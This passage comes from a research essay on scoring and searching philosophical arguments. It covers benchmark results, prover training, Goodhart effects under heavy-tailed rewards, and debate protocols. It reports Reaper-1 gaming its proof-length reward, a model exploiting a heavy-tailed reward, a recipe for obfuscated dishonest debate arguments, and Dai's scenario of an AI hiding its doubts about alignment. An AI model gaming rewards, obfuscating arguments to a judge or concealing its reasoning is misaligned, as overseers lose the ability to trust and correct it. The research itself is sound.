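This measure ignores whether a model's scores are too high or too low overall, which matters little when a search only has to choose among branches. Measures based on exact scores can mislead. When Cooper and colleagues used mean squared error, only a few frontier models did better than a rule that gave every critique the average score of about 0.3.

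The table shows some of the ranking errors over 856 pairs of critiques, measured against Emery Cooper's ratings.

| Source of scores | Ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random scores | 0.173 |

Random scores put about half the pairs in the wrong order, so a model that reversed every pair would have an error of about 0.35. GPT-5 therefore got a little under a quarter of the comparisons wrong, with each comparison weighted by the gap between the expert's ratings.

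Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers, made little difference. With it, Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, and that the benefits do not extend to philosophy.

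Even GPT-5's result may overstate how well it judges critiques. The model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, while the team's long critiques are almost always strong. A model could therefore score well partly by recognizing who wrote a critique. That would not help in an automated search, where models would write all the critiques.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper by the same group, combines three benchmarks into one index. The main benchmark is the critique dataset, now called LMCA. Combining them should make it harder for a model to do well through quirks of one dataset, such as the writing style of its best critiques.

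Models score lower on broader tests of argument quality. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) turns 33 existing datasets into 46 tasks, nine of them about quality. In these, a model might have to choose the better of two arguments, rate an argument's quality as low, medium or high, or decide whether a claim needs revision. The score is the macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each possible answer and averages the results. A perfect score is 1. Two DeepSeek-R1 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, scored between 0.37 and 0.40 on the quality tasks, and the larger one was not clearly better. Instructions to reason step by step raised the smaller model's score from 0.33 to 0.42 on tasks about an argument's perspective, such as which side it supports, but only from 0.38 to 0.39 on the quality tasks.

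Both models are small and much less capable than frontier models. Some of the labels may also be unreliable. Cooper and colleagues note that several of the older datasets consist of one- or two-sentence arguments rated by crowd workers, who may have had little information on which to base their ratings. A low score on such data is weaker evidence of poor philosophical judgement than a large ranking error on expert ratings would be.

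### How far the experts agree

A model's disagreement with an expert means little if other experts disagree with that expert just as much. To measure how much experts disagree, four raters independently scored the same 52 critiques, and two others scored some of them. The raters then discussed the results for seven to eight hours over two meetings. They were instructed to change a rating only in response to a point about the texts, not merely because others disagreed.

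Cooper and colleagues compared each set of ratings with the average of the final ones. They used a second measure, which averages the differences across the rubric and gives half the weight to the overall score. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement, the results were:

| Ratings | Difference from the final average |
|---|---|
| Experts, before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Experts, after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
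| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

The experts' final ratings have an advantage because they are part of the average they are compared with. But even the experts' first ratings were closer to that average than GPT-5's were. Some of the early disagreement came from simple mistakes. Emery Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before she saw anyone else's, and this alone brought her difference from the final average down from 0.123 to 0.077.

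Most large disagreements arose because the raters interpreted a text differently or differed on how much detail a critique needs to refute a position. After discussion, their scores were usually within 0.3 of each other. In one case they closely agreed on a critique's strength even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was true. This supports the idea that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions.

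Three large disagreements remained. One was about how to interpret a text. Another was about a critique of the claim that poverty does not make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compares a person born without legs to one whose government removed their legs at birth, and argues that it is odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Its overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how persuasive the rater found the comparison.

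The third concerned a proposal that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic mix, relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Its overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters disagreed about whether anyone proposing this would already have taken the objection into account.

In the housing case, an argument graph could record that the proposal's defender had already considered the right to choose where to live, so a rater would know that merely mentioning it adds little. More context would not resolve the disagreement about freedom, because the raters understood the example and reacted to it differently. A system should therefore store the spread of ratings as well as their average. An average of 0.5 may mean that everyone finds an objection moderately strong, or that half the raters find it decisive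 and half find it worthless.

The measured agreement also depends on who the raters were, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that a different group might have disagreed more about intuitions.

### Forecasting which direction will pay off

All of these raters judged existing critiques, but a search must often choose a direction before the argument exists. *TASTE* comes closer to this choice by testing whether models, given two proposals for AI safety research, can tell which one experienced researchers prefer (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026).

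Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety evaluation had never tried. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them assessed the proposals for each question, first alone and then after a discussion in pairs.

At first, the researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, about what chance would produce. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that a researcher made after discussion and with strong confidence. The final benchmark keeps only confident judgements in which the two proposals' scores differ by at least two points. For these 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate human agreement at 77%.

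The human figure is an estimate, because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. The estimate compares one score for each proposal, given by researchers who had not discussed that proposal with the person who supplied the label. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The filtering removed unclear cases, which a search would also face, so the human figure applies to unusually clear ones.

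Claude Fable 5, the best of the 19 models tested, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and the worst model agreed about 41% of the time. On 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so only Fable 5 did better than chance, and only narrowly. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort setting to 60% at the highest. None of the other models Baig and colleagues tested this way improved consistently with more reasoning. They also traced some of the errors to specific biases. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, despite a warning in the rubric. On the 18 pairs where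 both proposals answered the same question, removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points.

A similar bias in philosophy could lead a model comparing arguments about machine consciousness to rate one that answers the question as stated higher than one that shows the question is confused. A system could reduce the order bias by running each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time. It could limit the bias toward direct answers by scoring some arguments without showing the model the original question.

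In a comment on the post announcing *TASTE*, a reader objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time to form a considered opinion. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. The labels also record which proposals researchers preferred, not which would have succeeded, so the test can show that models disagree with experts but not who is right.

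Other tests, such as *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), come closer to measuring results. In *TasteVal*, a model receives a fixed problem in AI research and repeatedly chooses experiments, which a separate coding agent runs. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human experts, though the uncertainty range is 1.15 to 4.37. Each result helps the model choose the next experiment, much as Lean's response helps a prover choose its next tactic.

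The problem was fixed in that test, and choosing a problem seems to be harder. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. An open-ended philosophical search is more like picking questions than like *TasteVal*, because it must choose its own subquestions and has no experimental results to show whether it chose well.

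One way to test a choice of direction is to see what researchers do next. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared over 90,000 of their proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities' broad directions but fell far behind on specific approaches. This method can test many proposals without expert raters, but it counts a good idea as a failure if nobody pursued it.

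Another approach, described in *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste*, uses *citation velocity*, the rate at which a paper gains citations, as a sign of how much it helped its field. In philosophy, this would credit a paper that many others try to refute. That could be an advantage, since a false thesis can still lead to valuable work. But an author's fame also attracts citations, and the debate over an important idea may take decades to begin.

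### The author's choice as evidence

Readers already use one kind of score before they study an argument, which is who thought it worth writing. In July 2026, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued that this is a reason for journals to reject papers written by AI. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

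1. Readers have limited time and expertise, so they need evidence about an argument's quality before they examine it closely.
2. When an expert works to put a view into words, that effort is evidence that the view deserves attention.
3. An expert who only approves a model's text provides weaker evidence, because it is easy to nod along to wording one would not have chosen.
4. So a text gives readers less reason to study it if a model wrote it, even if an expert would have produced exactly the same words.

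Schwitzgebel's argument is about where to direct attention, which is also the problem in guiding a search. A philosopher who spends months on a paper has usually passed over many other ideas, but no comparable selection goes into any one of ten thousand arguments that a model generates with little effort. Schwitzgebel accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, and does not oppose every use of language models in philosophical writing.

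In one reply, the philosopher Dale Miller says that publication in a leading journal is such strong evidence of quality that it matters little whether a human wrote the paper. A commenter called Grumpy Logician disagrees, because papers in the same journal vary greatly and authors have usually thought about their topic longer than any reviewer. Miller grants that a respected philosopher's name would add something, but doubts that a paper by an unknown human deserves much more attention than one by an AI.

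Eli Alshanetsky accepts that an expert's choice of words is valuable evidence but objects to requiring human authorship, because nobody has a public way to verify it and editors would have to rely on pledges and their own suspicions. Patrick Lin defends skipping AI-assisted writing as a practical way to limit one's reading, since people who use AI can produce arguments faster than anyone can answer them.

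Matthew Braham asks whether a solution to the Riemann hypothesis or the hard problem of consciousness would not be worth reading if an AI had produced it. The difference between the two cases favours Schwitzgebel, because a proof checker can verify a formal proof before anyone spends weeks on it, but a reader must decide whether to study a theory of consciousness before knowing how good it is.

Schwitzgebel's argument also relies on the claim that human experts think better than language models, which may become less true. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg 2026) reports on a three-year study by Yibo Meng and colleagues of 16 philosophy scholars. In interviews, the participants consistently denied that AI could do real philosophy. But when they rated anonymous responses, they credited the AI's answers with kinds of originality usually associated with human philosophers. The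 study is too small to establish how good the answers were, but it suggests that raters should not know who wrote a text when scoring it for a search.

A search could also produce some of the evidence that Schwitzgebel values. That evidence comes partly from selection, and a system that developed thousands of arguments and submitted only three would have set aside nearly all its work. Readers would still need a record of how its earlier choices had turned out before giving this one much weight.

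### The AI Philosophy Competition

The AI Philosophy Competition, due to announce its results at the end of January 2027, could begin to provide such a record. It invited entrants to submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. AI had to generate most of each essay, though entrants could give it some guidance. The judges include the philosophers David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Branden Fitelson. The top three essays will receive $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and another $5,000 is available for creative methods.

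Selection matters because an entrant can generate hundreds of drafts for little money, but the limit is three essays. Each entrant had to report how they produced their essays, so the reports may show whether a model, a person or both chose the final ones. If a person chose a strong essay, its quality would reveal little about whether a model can recognize good work.

The judges' verdicts on the submitted essays are not enough to tell how well a selection method worked, because the rejected drafts might have been just as good. Entrants who kept their drafts could test this by asking philosophers to rate the submitted essays and a random sample of the rejected drafts, without telling them which were which. To test how well the system predicted which ideas were worth pursuing, entrants would also need the scores it gave each idea before it wrote the essay.

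## Learning to guide the search without a checker

Each proof that a prover finishes shows which of its choices were useful, so developers can train the prover's guidance on its own successes without anyone having to label them. A system that enters its three best essays in a competition gets much less feedback, because it learns nothing from the judges about the drafts it discarded.

### How a prover learns from its own proofs

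The training repeats a short loop:

1. The prover attempts thousands of problems with its current guidance.
2. A program keeps the attempts that ended in a valid proof and discards the rest.
3. It marks the choices that appear in each proof as good.
4. It adjusts the guidance so that the marked choices score higher, and the next round begins.

Suda's network for Vampire learns in this way to score clauses for the given-clause loop. At every point where Vampire had to pick a clause, each waiting clause that later appeared in the proof earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. Training treats the scores as if they set the odds of each pick:

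chance of picking C = exp(score of C) / Σ exp(score of D)

The sum covers every waiting clause D. Training raises the chance of picking the rewarded clauses. In the proof that 12 is even, four clauses are waiting at the start, and the proof uses all of them except the rule about adding 4. If every clause scores 0, each has a 25% chance of being picked. If training raises the scores of the other three to 2, the chance of picking the rule about adding 4 falls to about 4%.

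On problems that Vampire could solve both with and without the network, the network reduced the number of clauses Vampire had to pick by a factor of 5.5 on average. This more than made up for the computation needed to run the network, which was about a third of the total. In a longer run on TPTP, a standard collection of problems for provers, Vampire with the network solved 49 problems that had no recorded solution by any prover.

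Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026), in *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, repeated the loop for 25 rounds on TPTP and on three collections exported from proof assistants. The table shows how many problems Vampire solved in about 12 seconds each. The TPTP row is for problems from the training set, and the other rows are for problems the network had not seen.

| Collection | Default guidance | Trained guidance | Gain |
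|---|---|---|---|
| TPTP | 8,511 of 15,500 | 10,864 | 27.6% |
| Mizar40 | 1,543 of 5,000 | 3,101 | 101.0% |
| Isabelle | 2,178 of 5,000 | 2,715 | 24.7% |
| CoqHammer | 399 of 5,000 | 772 | 93.5% |

Good guidance can also make up for having fewer restrictions on inferences. Vampire normally restricts which inferences it may draw. Without these restrictions, it solved 40.4% of TPTP problems instead of 55.3%, but training raised this to 61.3%. This is mildly encouraging for philosophy, where almost nothing restricts what step an argument can take next.

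The gains did not carry over to other collections, where a trained network usually made Vampire perform worse than its default guidance did. The only apparent exception was the TPTP network, which helped on Mizar40, but TPTP contains 1,840 problems exported from Mizar. When Chvalovský and colleagues removed those problems and retrained the network, the benefit disappeared. They suspect that the networks mostly learn how each collection encodes its problems, although they have not found one clear explanation. A single network trained on all four collections did nearly as well on each as the network specialized for it.

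These networks have only about 250,000 parameters, so a large language model may generalize much better. Still, all four collections use the same logic and the same prover. A scorer for philosophical arguments would have to apply what it learned from checkable questions to very different questions.

Reaper-1, the model that proposes and evaluates tactics for Reap, has 1.7 billion parameters and went through five stages of reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues had it search for proofs of about 25,000 problems and kept only the proofs that Lean accepted. They trained the model to reproduce the tactics in those proofs and to predict how much work remained at each point. The search budget doubled with each new stage, from 512 simulations per search to 8,192. Given eight attempts at each of 244 separate test problems, the model solved 134 before the first stage and 191 after the last.

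The model also learned to exploit its training signal, which measured proof length in tactics, regardless of how much each tactic did. On 151 problems the model could solve both before and after this training, the average proof shrank from 21.7 tactics to 5.2. But the median tactic grew from 19 characters to 66, and Lean's median time to run one rose from 12 milliseconds to 43. Part of the change was real progress, but Wang and colleagues found that the model also lowered the count by packing several steps into one tactic, without reducing the work.

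### What errors in the guidance cost

Reaper-1's habit of packing steps together only slows its search, because Lean still rejects every invalid proof. Lean also keeps invalid proofs out of the next round of training, so a prover with bad guidance finds fewer proofs to learn from, but the ones it finds are valid.

A philosophical search has no such filter. Its scorer influences which arguments the system develops and which ones it finally accepts, so an error in the scorer can become an error in the conclusion. If developers then train the system on the accepted arguments, the error also enters the next version of the guidance.

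Errors can spread quickly in this way. Suppose that 1% of a model's arguments rely on a certain fallacy, and that the scorer accepts those arguments twice as often as the rest. If each new model reproduces the mix of arguments that the scorer accepted, the odds of the fallacy double every round. The fallacy appears in 24% of the arguments after five rounds and 91% after ten. The scorer's average rating would rise throughout, so the developers might mistake the change for progress.

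### Picking the best of many

Errors in a score matter even if nobody retrains the model, because choosing the top-scored argument favours arguments that the scorer overrates. Let the true quality of an argument and the scorer's error be independent, and let each follow the standard normal distribution, so that the average argument has a quality of 0. The score is the sum of the two. If a system picks the highest-scored of 100 arguments, the expected result is as follows:

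1. The score has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41.
2. The largest of 100 draws from the standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the winning score averages 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.55.
3. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each supplies half of the winning score. The expected quality is therefore 1.77.

The winner's score is twice its actual quality, but choosing by score is still better than choosing at random, which would give an expected quality of 0. Choosing with a perfect scorer would give 2.51.

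This reassuring result depends on the error having thin tails, so that very large errors are extremely rare. A few philosophical arguments may persuade almost everyone and still be wrong. Suppose one argument in a thousand contains a trick that lifts its score above every argument without one. Suppose also that tricks are unrelated to quality and vary so much in strength that the argument with the strongest trick always scores highest. Then whenever any of the arguments contains a trick, the top-scoring argument is on average no better than one chosen at random.

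| Arguments scored | Expected quality, normal error only | Expected quality with rare tricks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

When tricks are present, searching roughly 140 arguments gives the best result. Larger searches do worse because they are more likely to find a trick, and at 10,000 arguments selection no longer helps.

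*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the error is independent of quality and its tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, raising the score required for selection eventually brings expected quality back to the ordinary average. If the error has thin enough tails and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps rising. The paper also simulates selection from up to 65,536 candidates. Quality kept rising when the error was normal. With moderately heavy tails, quality rose at first in five of six combinations, then began to fall after roughly 100 to 1,000 candidates. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, selection never helped.

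Thin tails are not enough if the size of the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a scorer judges very good and very bad items perfectly but makes large errors on those in the middle. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. Items between −1 and 1 receive a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others receive none. The error is unbiased at every level of quality, but a score above 4 is more than 500 times as likely to come from a mediocre item as from one whose quality is above 4. Raters of philosophy could have this problem if they easily recognize brilliant and terrible arguments but vary widely on competent ones.

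Capping the score limits how far a persuasive bad argument can outscore a good one, but it doesn't help tell them apart. The expert ratings of critiques run from 0 to 1, which limits the size of any single error. But excellent arguments score near 1, and a persuasive bad argument can too.

Training a model on the score is riskier than picking from a fixed set of candidates. Picking the best of 100 can make any argument at most 100 times as likely as before, but training has no such limit, so developers usually add a penalty based on *KL divergence*, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved, on average, from the original model's. Kwa and colleagues proved that when scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score with almost no penalty. For example, if one in a million of the original model's outputs scored 10,000, a trained model that produced such outputs one time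 in a thousand would raise the average score by about 10, with a KL divergence of less than 0.01.

To see this happen, they trained a small language model on a score that combined an ordinary measure of text quality with a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the", which they designed to cause the failure. Early in training the model wrote reasonable text, but later it filled its answers with "the" while the score passed a billion, even though the KL penalty was active throughout. They also examined two existing reward models, the scorers developers use to train chatbots, and these mostly appeared to have thin tails.

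Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, suggest replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalizes a large increase in the probability of a rare output much more heavily. They prove that this limits how far the expected score can rise. They also study choosing the best of n candidates, where the top score can grow in proportion to (log n)^(1/θ) and a smaller θ means a heavier tail. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 doubles log n, which raises the top score by a factor of about 1.4 when θ is 2, as for normally distributed errors, but by a factor of 4 when θ is ½. Developers of a philosophical search could therefore check whether the top score climbs unusually fast as the number of candidates grows. Rare errors may be responsible if it does, though a few outstanding arguments would produce the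 same pattern.

### Ratings, agreement and survival

Expert ratings are the most direct replacement for a checker, but there are far too few of them to use the way provers use proofs. Training Vampire for 25 rounds on 15,000 problems involves 375,000 attempts. At ten minutes per attempt, an expert would need 62,500 hours to rate the results, or about 31 years of full-time work. Developers would have to train a model on a small set of ratings and let it score everything else, which brings back the problem of the search selecting for the model's errors.

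A small set of ratings may also miss the most dangerous errors. If one argument in a thousand contains a trick, a random sample of 951 arguments, the number of critiques in the dataset by Cooper and colleagues, has a 39% chance of containing none. The scorer could match the experts closely on that sample and still fail in a large search. Experts would do better to rate the arguments that the scorer ranks highest, because the search concentrates the scorer's errors there. Their ratings could then correct the scorer before the next round.

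Agreement among several judges is much easier to obtain. In the normal example, the expected quality of the highest-scoring of 100 arguments is 2.51 / √(1 + v), where v is the variance of the error after averaging the judges' scores. This is 1.77 with one judge and would be 2.38 with nine judges whose errors were independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.39, as in Kohli's test of nine models that judged entailment, it would be 2.08, and adding more judges could not raise it above 2.13.

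Averaging the judges' scores is worth doing because it reduces ordinary noise, but it doesn't correct for a trick that fools every judge. It can even make an argument that uses such a trick stand out more, because the other arguments' scores become less spread out.

A third option is to count an argument as successful if it survives criticism. This is close to how philosophers treat published work, and an argument graph already records which objections have answers. A critic also looks for specific faults, which a judge giving an overall score may overlook. But training on survival would reward arguments whose critics were weak or whose faults were well hidden, and a model might learn to write long or vague arguments in which critics can't find a specific fault.

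### Debate

Debate is meant to make criticism reliable by giving both sides a reason to find faults. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) dates the original proposal to 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. They break the dispute into smaller and smaller questions until they reach one the judge can settle.

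For example, one system might write a large change to a program, and its opponent might claim that a function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step. The opponent disputes a step that relies on an external library, and the two disagree about which version is in use. The judge can look that up without reading the program. If the opponent can always find the faulty step, lying is a losing strategy, and the judge has to check only one small part of a long argument.

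The 2018 theory assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe what happened when people with ordinary abilities debated physics questions. The dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could find the error. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

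Their standard illustration uses a very large number that a fast test has shown is not prime, though nobody knows how to find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into two ranges, and asserts that neither range contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these assertions is false but cannot tell which. Twenty rounds of dividing each range in two produce more than a million small ranges, and almost any that the judge checks will contain no factor.

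Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for producing such arguments on ordinary topics:

1. Start with the answer to be defended.
2. Find a further claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the claim sounds natural and would support the answer.
4. Assert the claim, argue that it implies the answer, and repeat.

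If the answer is wrong and ten such claims are independent, each with an even chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 1 in 1,024. The debater will almost certainly have asserted something false, and can use it as a premise. But nobody, including the debater, may know which claim is false.

An honest argument can look the same to a judge as a dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano found that correct physics arguments could also have dozens of steps, and an error in any one could spoil the conclusion. To be 90% sure of an argument with 30 independent steps, a judge would have to be about 99.6% sure of each step. Few philosophical premises deserve that much confidence. A critic who says "there must be a mistake somewhere" in a long argument for machine consciousness may be right, but could make the same objection to a sound argument.

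### Putting probabilities on the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the error. In their *prover-estimator debate*, the prover divides the claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim. A human judges the last subclaim. The prover earns a reward only for pointing out a real error in the probabilities, and the size of the reward depends on the size of the error.

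Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a probability of 0.9 of being true. Most of the subclaims the prover could pick are true, so the estimator is usually off by only 0.1. If the prover repeats this with the next set of subclaims, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover gains very little from hiding the flaw, because it would need to know where the flaw is to benefit.

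Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can on average match any dishonest prover that has a comparable amount of computing. An honest prover can also win, but only with a *stable* argument, in which small errors in the subclaims cannot change the conclusion much. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion can be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. The paper's first version defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong, but a revision has corrected the error.

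They give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. An argument that needs all q of its premises has a ρ of q, because a single false premise leaves the conclusion unsupported. With 30 premises, a 2% chance of error in each could add up to a 60% chance that the conclusion is unsupported.

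Many philosophical arguments are fragile in this sense. The traditional analysis of knowledge holds only if it classifies every case correctly, so a single Gettier case can refute it. An argument for moral caution about AI systems could be much more stable if it combined several independent considerations. Prover-estimator debate would favour the more stable kind. It rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. A philosophical search that used it might avoid many errors but also reject some of the field's best work.

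There are practical limits too. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds. With a ρ of 10 and three rounds, this is one ten-thousandth of a point, which is a weak training signal. The bound on the estimator's compute grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim in a step.

### Testing debate with weaker judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested a simpler form of debate. A strong model answered a question, a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison, called *consultancy*, the first model defended its answer and there was no critic. The questions were 976 programming problems with automatic tests and 120 visual logic puzzles with known solutions. The table gives the change in the judge's macro-F1 score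 when a critic took part.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes were too small to distinguish from chance. In the three successful pairings, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. These errors do the most damage in training because they reward bad reasoning.

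Elasky and colleagues found that the successful pairings differed from the others in two ways. The critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and once the critic had spoken, the judge did much less checking of its own and summarized the objection instead. These two conditions are a plausible explanation, but it needs further testing because there were only five pairings.

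Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. If that held for philosophy, a system could obtain one independent critique of each argument and use the rest of its budget elsewhere. It would also need to have the judge test each critique, which is possible for some philosophical objections. A judge can check whether Aunt Dahlia's first premise asserts a duty or only reports a belief, and should reject a critique that confuses the two. It is harder to say how a judge would test a critique that only calls the conclusion implausible.

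The evidence for debate may not transfer to such disputes. The physics questions, programming problems and logic puzzles all had known answers, so the researchers could tell when a judge had been misled. The theory of prover-estimator debate also assumes that each question has a correct answer and that human judgement is right about the simplest subclaims. A debate about knowledge might end with the question of whether the driver knows that the building is a barn, and thoughtful people disagree about that. Elasky and colleagues describe transfer to areas without automatic checks as an untested hypothesis.

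Developers could narrow the gap with questions that are philosophical in style but have known answers. They could take a formal argument that a proof checker accepts, write it out in prose, and change one step so that the conclusion no longer follows. Because they would know where the flaw was, they could tell whether a critic had found it and whether the judge had believed a false accusation. This would test for errors of reasoning, but not for doubtful premises. Vampire's guidance failed to transfer between collections, which is a reason to test on several kinds of argument before relying on the result.

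### Can alignment training distort philosophy?

A scorer can also be wrong because its developers have a stake in the answer. Dai argues that training an AI to be aligned may damage its philosophical reasoning in this way. The argument assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs can influence its behaviour, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody has solved metaethics, the study of what values are and whether moral claims can be objectively true. A competent reasoner should therefore be uncertain about it.
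2. On some plausible views, an AI should not always do what humans want. If there are objective moral truths, for example, they may conflict with human wishes.
3. A competent AI would therefore have some doubt about whether it ought to be aligned with humans.
4. Alignment training discourages that doubt, so it may suppress or distort the reasoning that leads to it.

Dai describes several forms the distortion could take. The AI might become confident that there are no objective moral truths, since that view is easiest to reconcile with serving human wishes. It might express uncertainty about ethics in general but never apply it to its own values. Or it might keep its doubts and learn to hide them. A related conflict arises if the AI must accept correction from people who understand the issue less well. Dai is unsure how much weight to give the argument.

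In a search, such training would act like a scorer that marks down any branch leading towards an unwelcome conclusion. Adding judges would not help if they had all had similar training. The effect might also be hard to notice, because the system could reason well about knowledge or Newcomb's problem and go wrong mainly on questions about AI systems and their obligations.

The best reply comes from a commenter on Dai's argument, who suggests dividing the work among systems that research philosophy without treating themselves as agents, systems that use that research to plan on people's behalf, and tools that only follow instructions. The system doing philosophy would then have no loyalty that its conclusions could threaten. The commenter thinks some version of the conflict might still affect this arrangement.

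Separating the systems suits a search over arguments, because developers can reward the research system for how well it reasons, whatever it concludes. But the research system would probably start from the same kind of general-purpose model as the others and could inherit their training. The planning system would also have to respond to the findings. If the research system concluded that people were making a serious moral mistake, the planning system would face the conflict that Dai describes.

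Someone can also doubt a commitment and keep it. A judge, for example, can apply a law while questioning whether it is just. Similarly, an AI could regard metaethics as unsettled and still accept human oversight, perhaps because it might be wrong and people need a way to correct it. This weakens the argument that uncertainty leads to misalignment, but it doesn't answer Dai's concern that training may penalize expressing doubt along with disloyal behaviour.

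Researchers could look for the distortion directly by writing pairs of arguments with the same structure, one concluding that an AI may refuse an instruction and the other that a human employee may. They could ask philosophers how much the two arguments in each pair differ in strength, then have a model score the arguments before and after its alignment training. If training lowered the scores of the arguments about AI much more than those of their counterparts, and the philosophers could identify no reason for the difference, the scorer would be unsafe to use on that topic.

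## Dividing effort among branches and knowing when to stop

A system with a reliable score for every argument would still have to decide how much work to give each branch and when to end the search.

### What an hour of thinking is worth

In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each computation as an action that uses resources and may lead to a better choice. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the *value of computation* as the expected improvement in the decision from doing a computation and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. A system should choose the computation with the highest value and stop when none has a positive value.

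Suppose a laboratory can require human approval for everything an AI system does, which is worth 6 on some scale, or let the system act alone. Acting alone has a 25% chance of being worth 11 and a 75% chance of being worth 3. Its average value is 5, so the laboratory would choose approval. An investigation that revealed the true value would let the laboratory switch if acting alone were worth 11, for an expected gain of 0.25 × (11 − 6) = 1.25. The investigation is worth doing if the resources it uses are worth less than 1.25 on the same scale. An investigation that could only make the laboratory more confident in its existing choice would be worth nothing.

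Programs often simplify the calculation by assuming that they will do at most one more computation. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) shows that this shortcut tends to end the search too early, because it often takes more than one result to change a decision. For example, suppose the default option is worth 5, and an argument for an alternative has two doubtful premises, each with an independent 50% chance of being true. The alternative is worth 8 if both are true and nothing otherwise. Each check of a premise subtracts 0.3 from the final value. Even if the first premise is true, the alternative is worth only 4 on average, so one check cannot change the decision, and a program using the shortcut would stop. But checking the first premise, and then the second if the first is true, gains 3 a quarter of the time, or 0.75 on average, while the checks subtract only 0.45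 on average.

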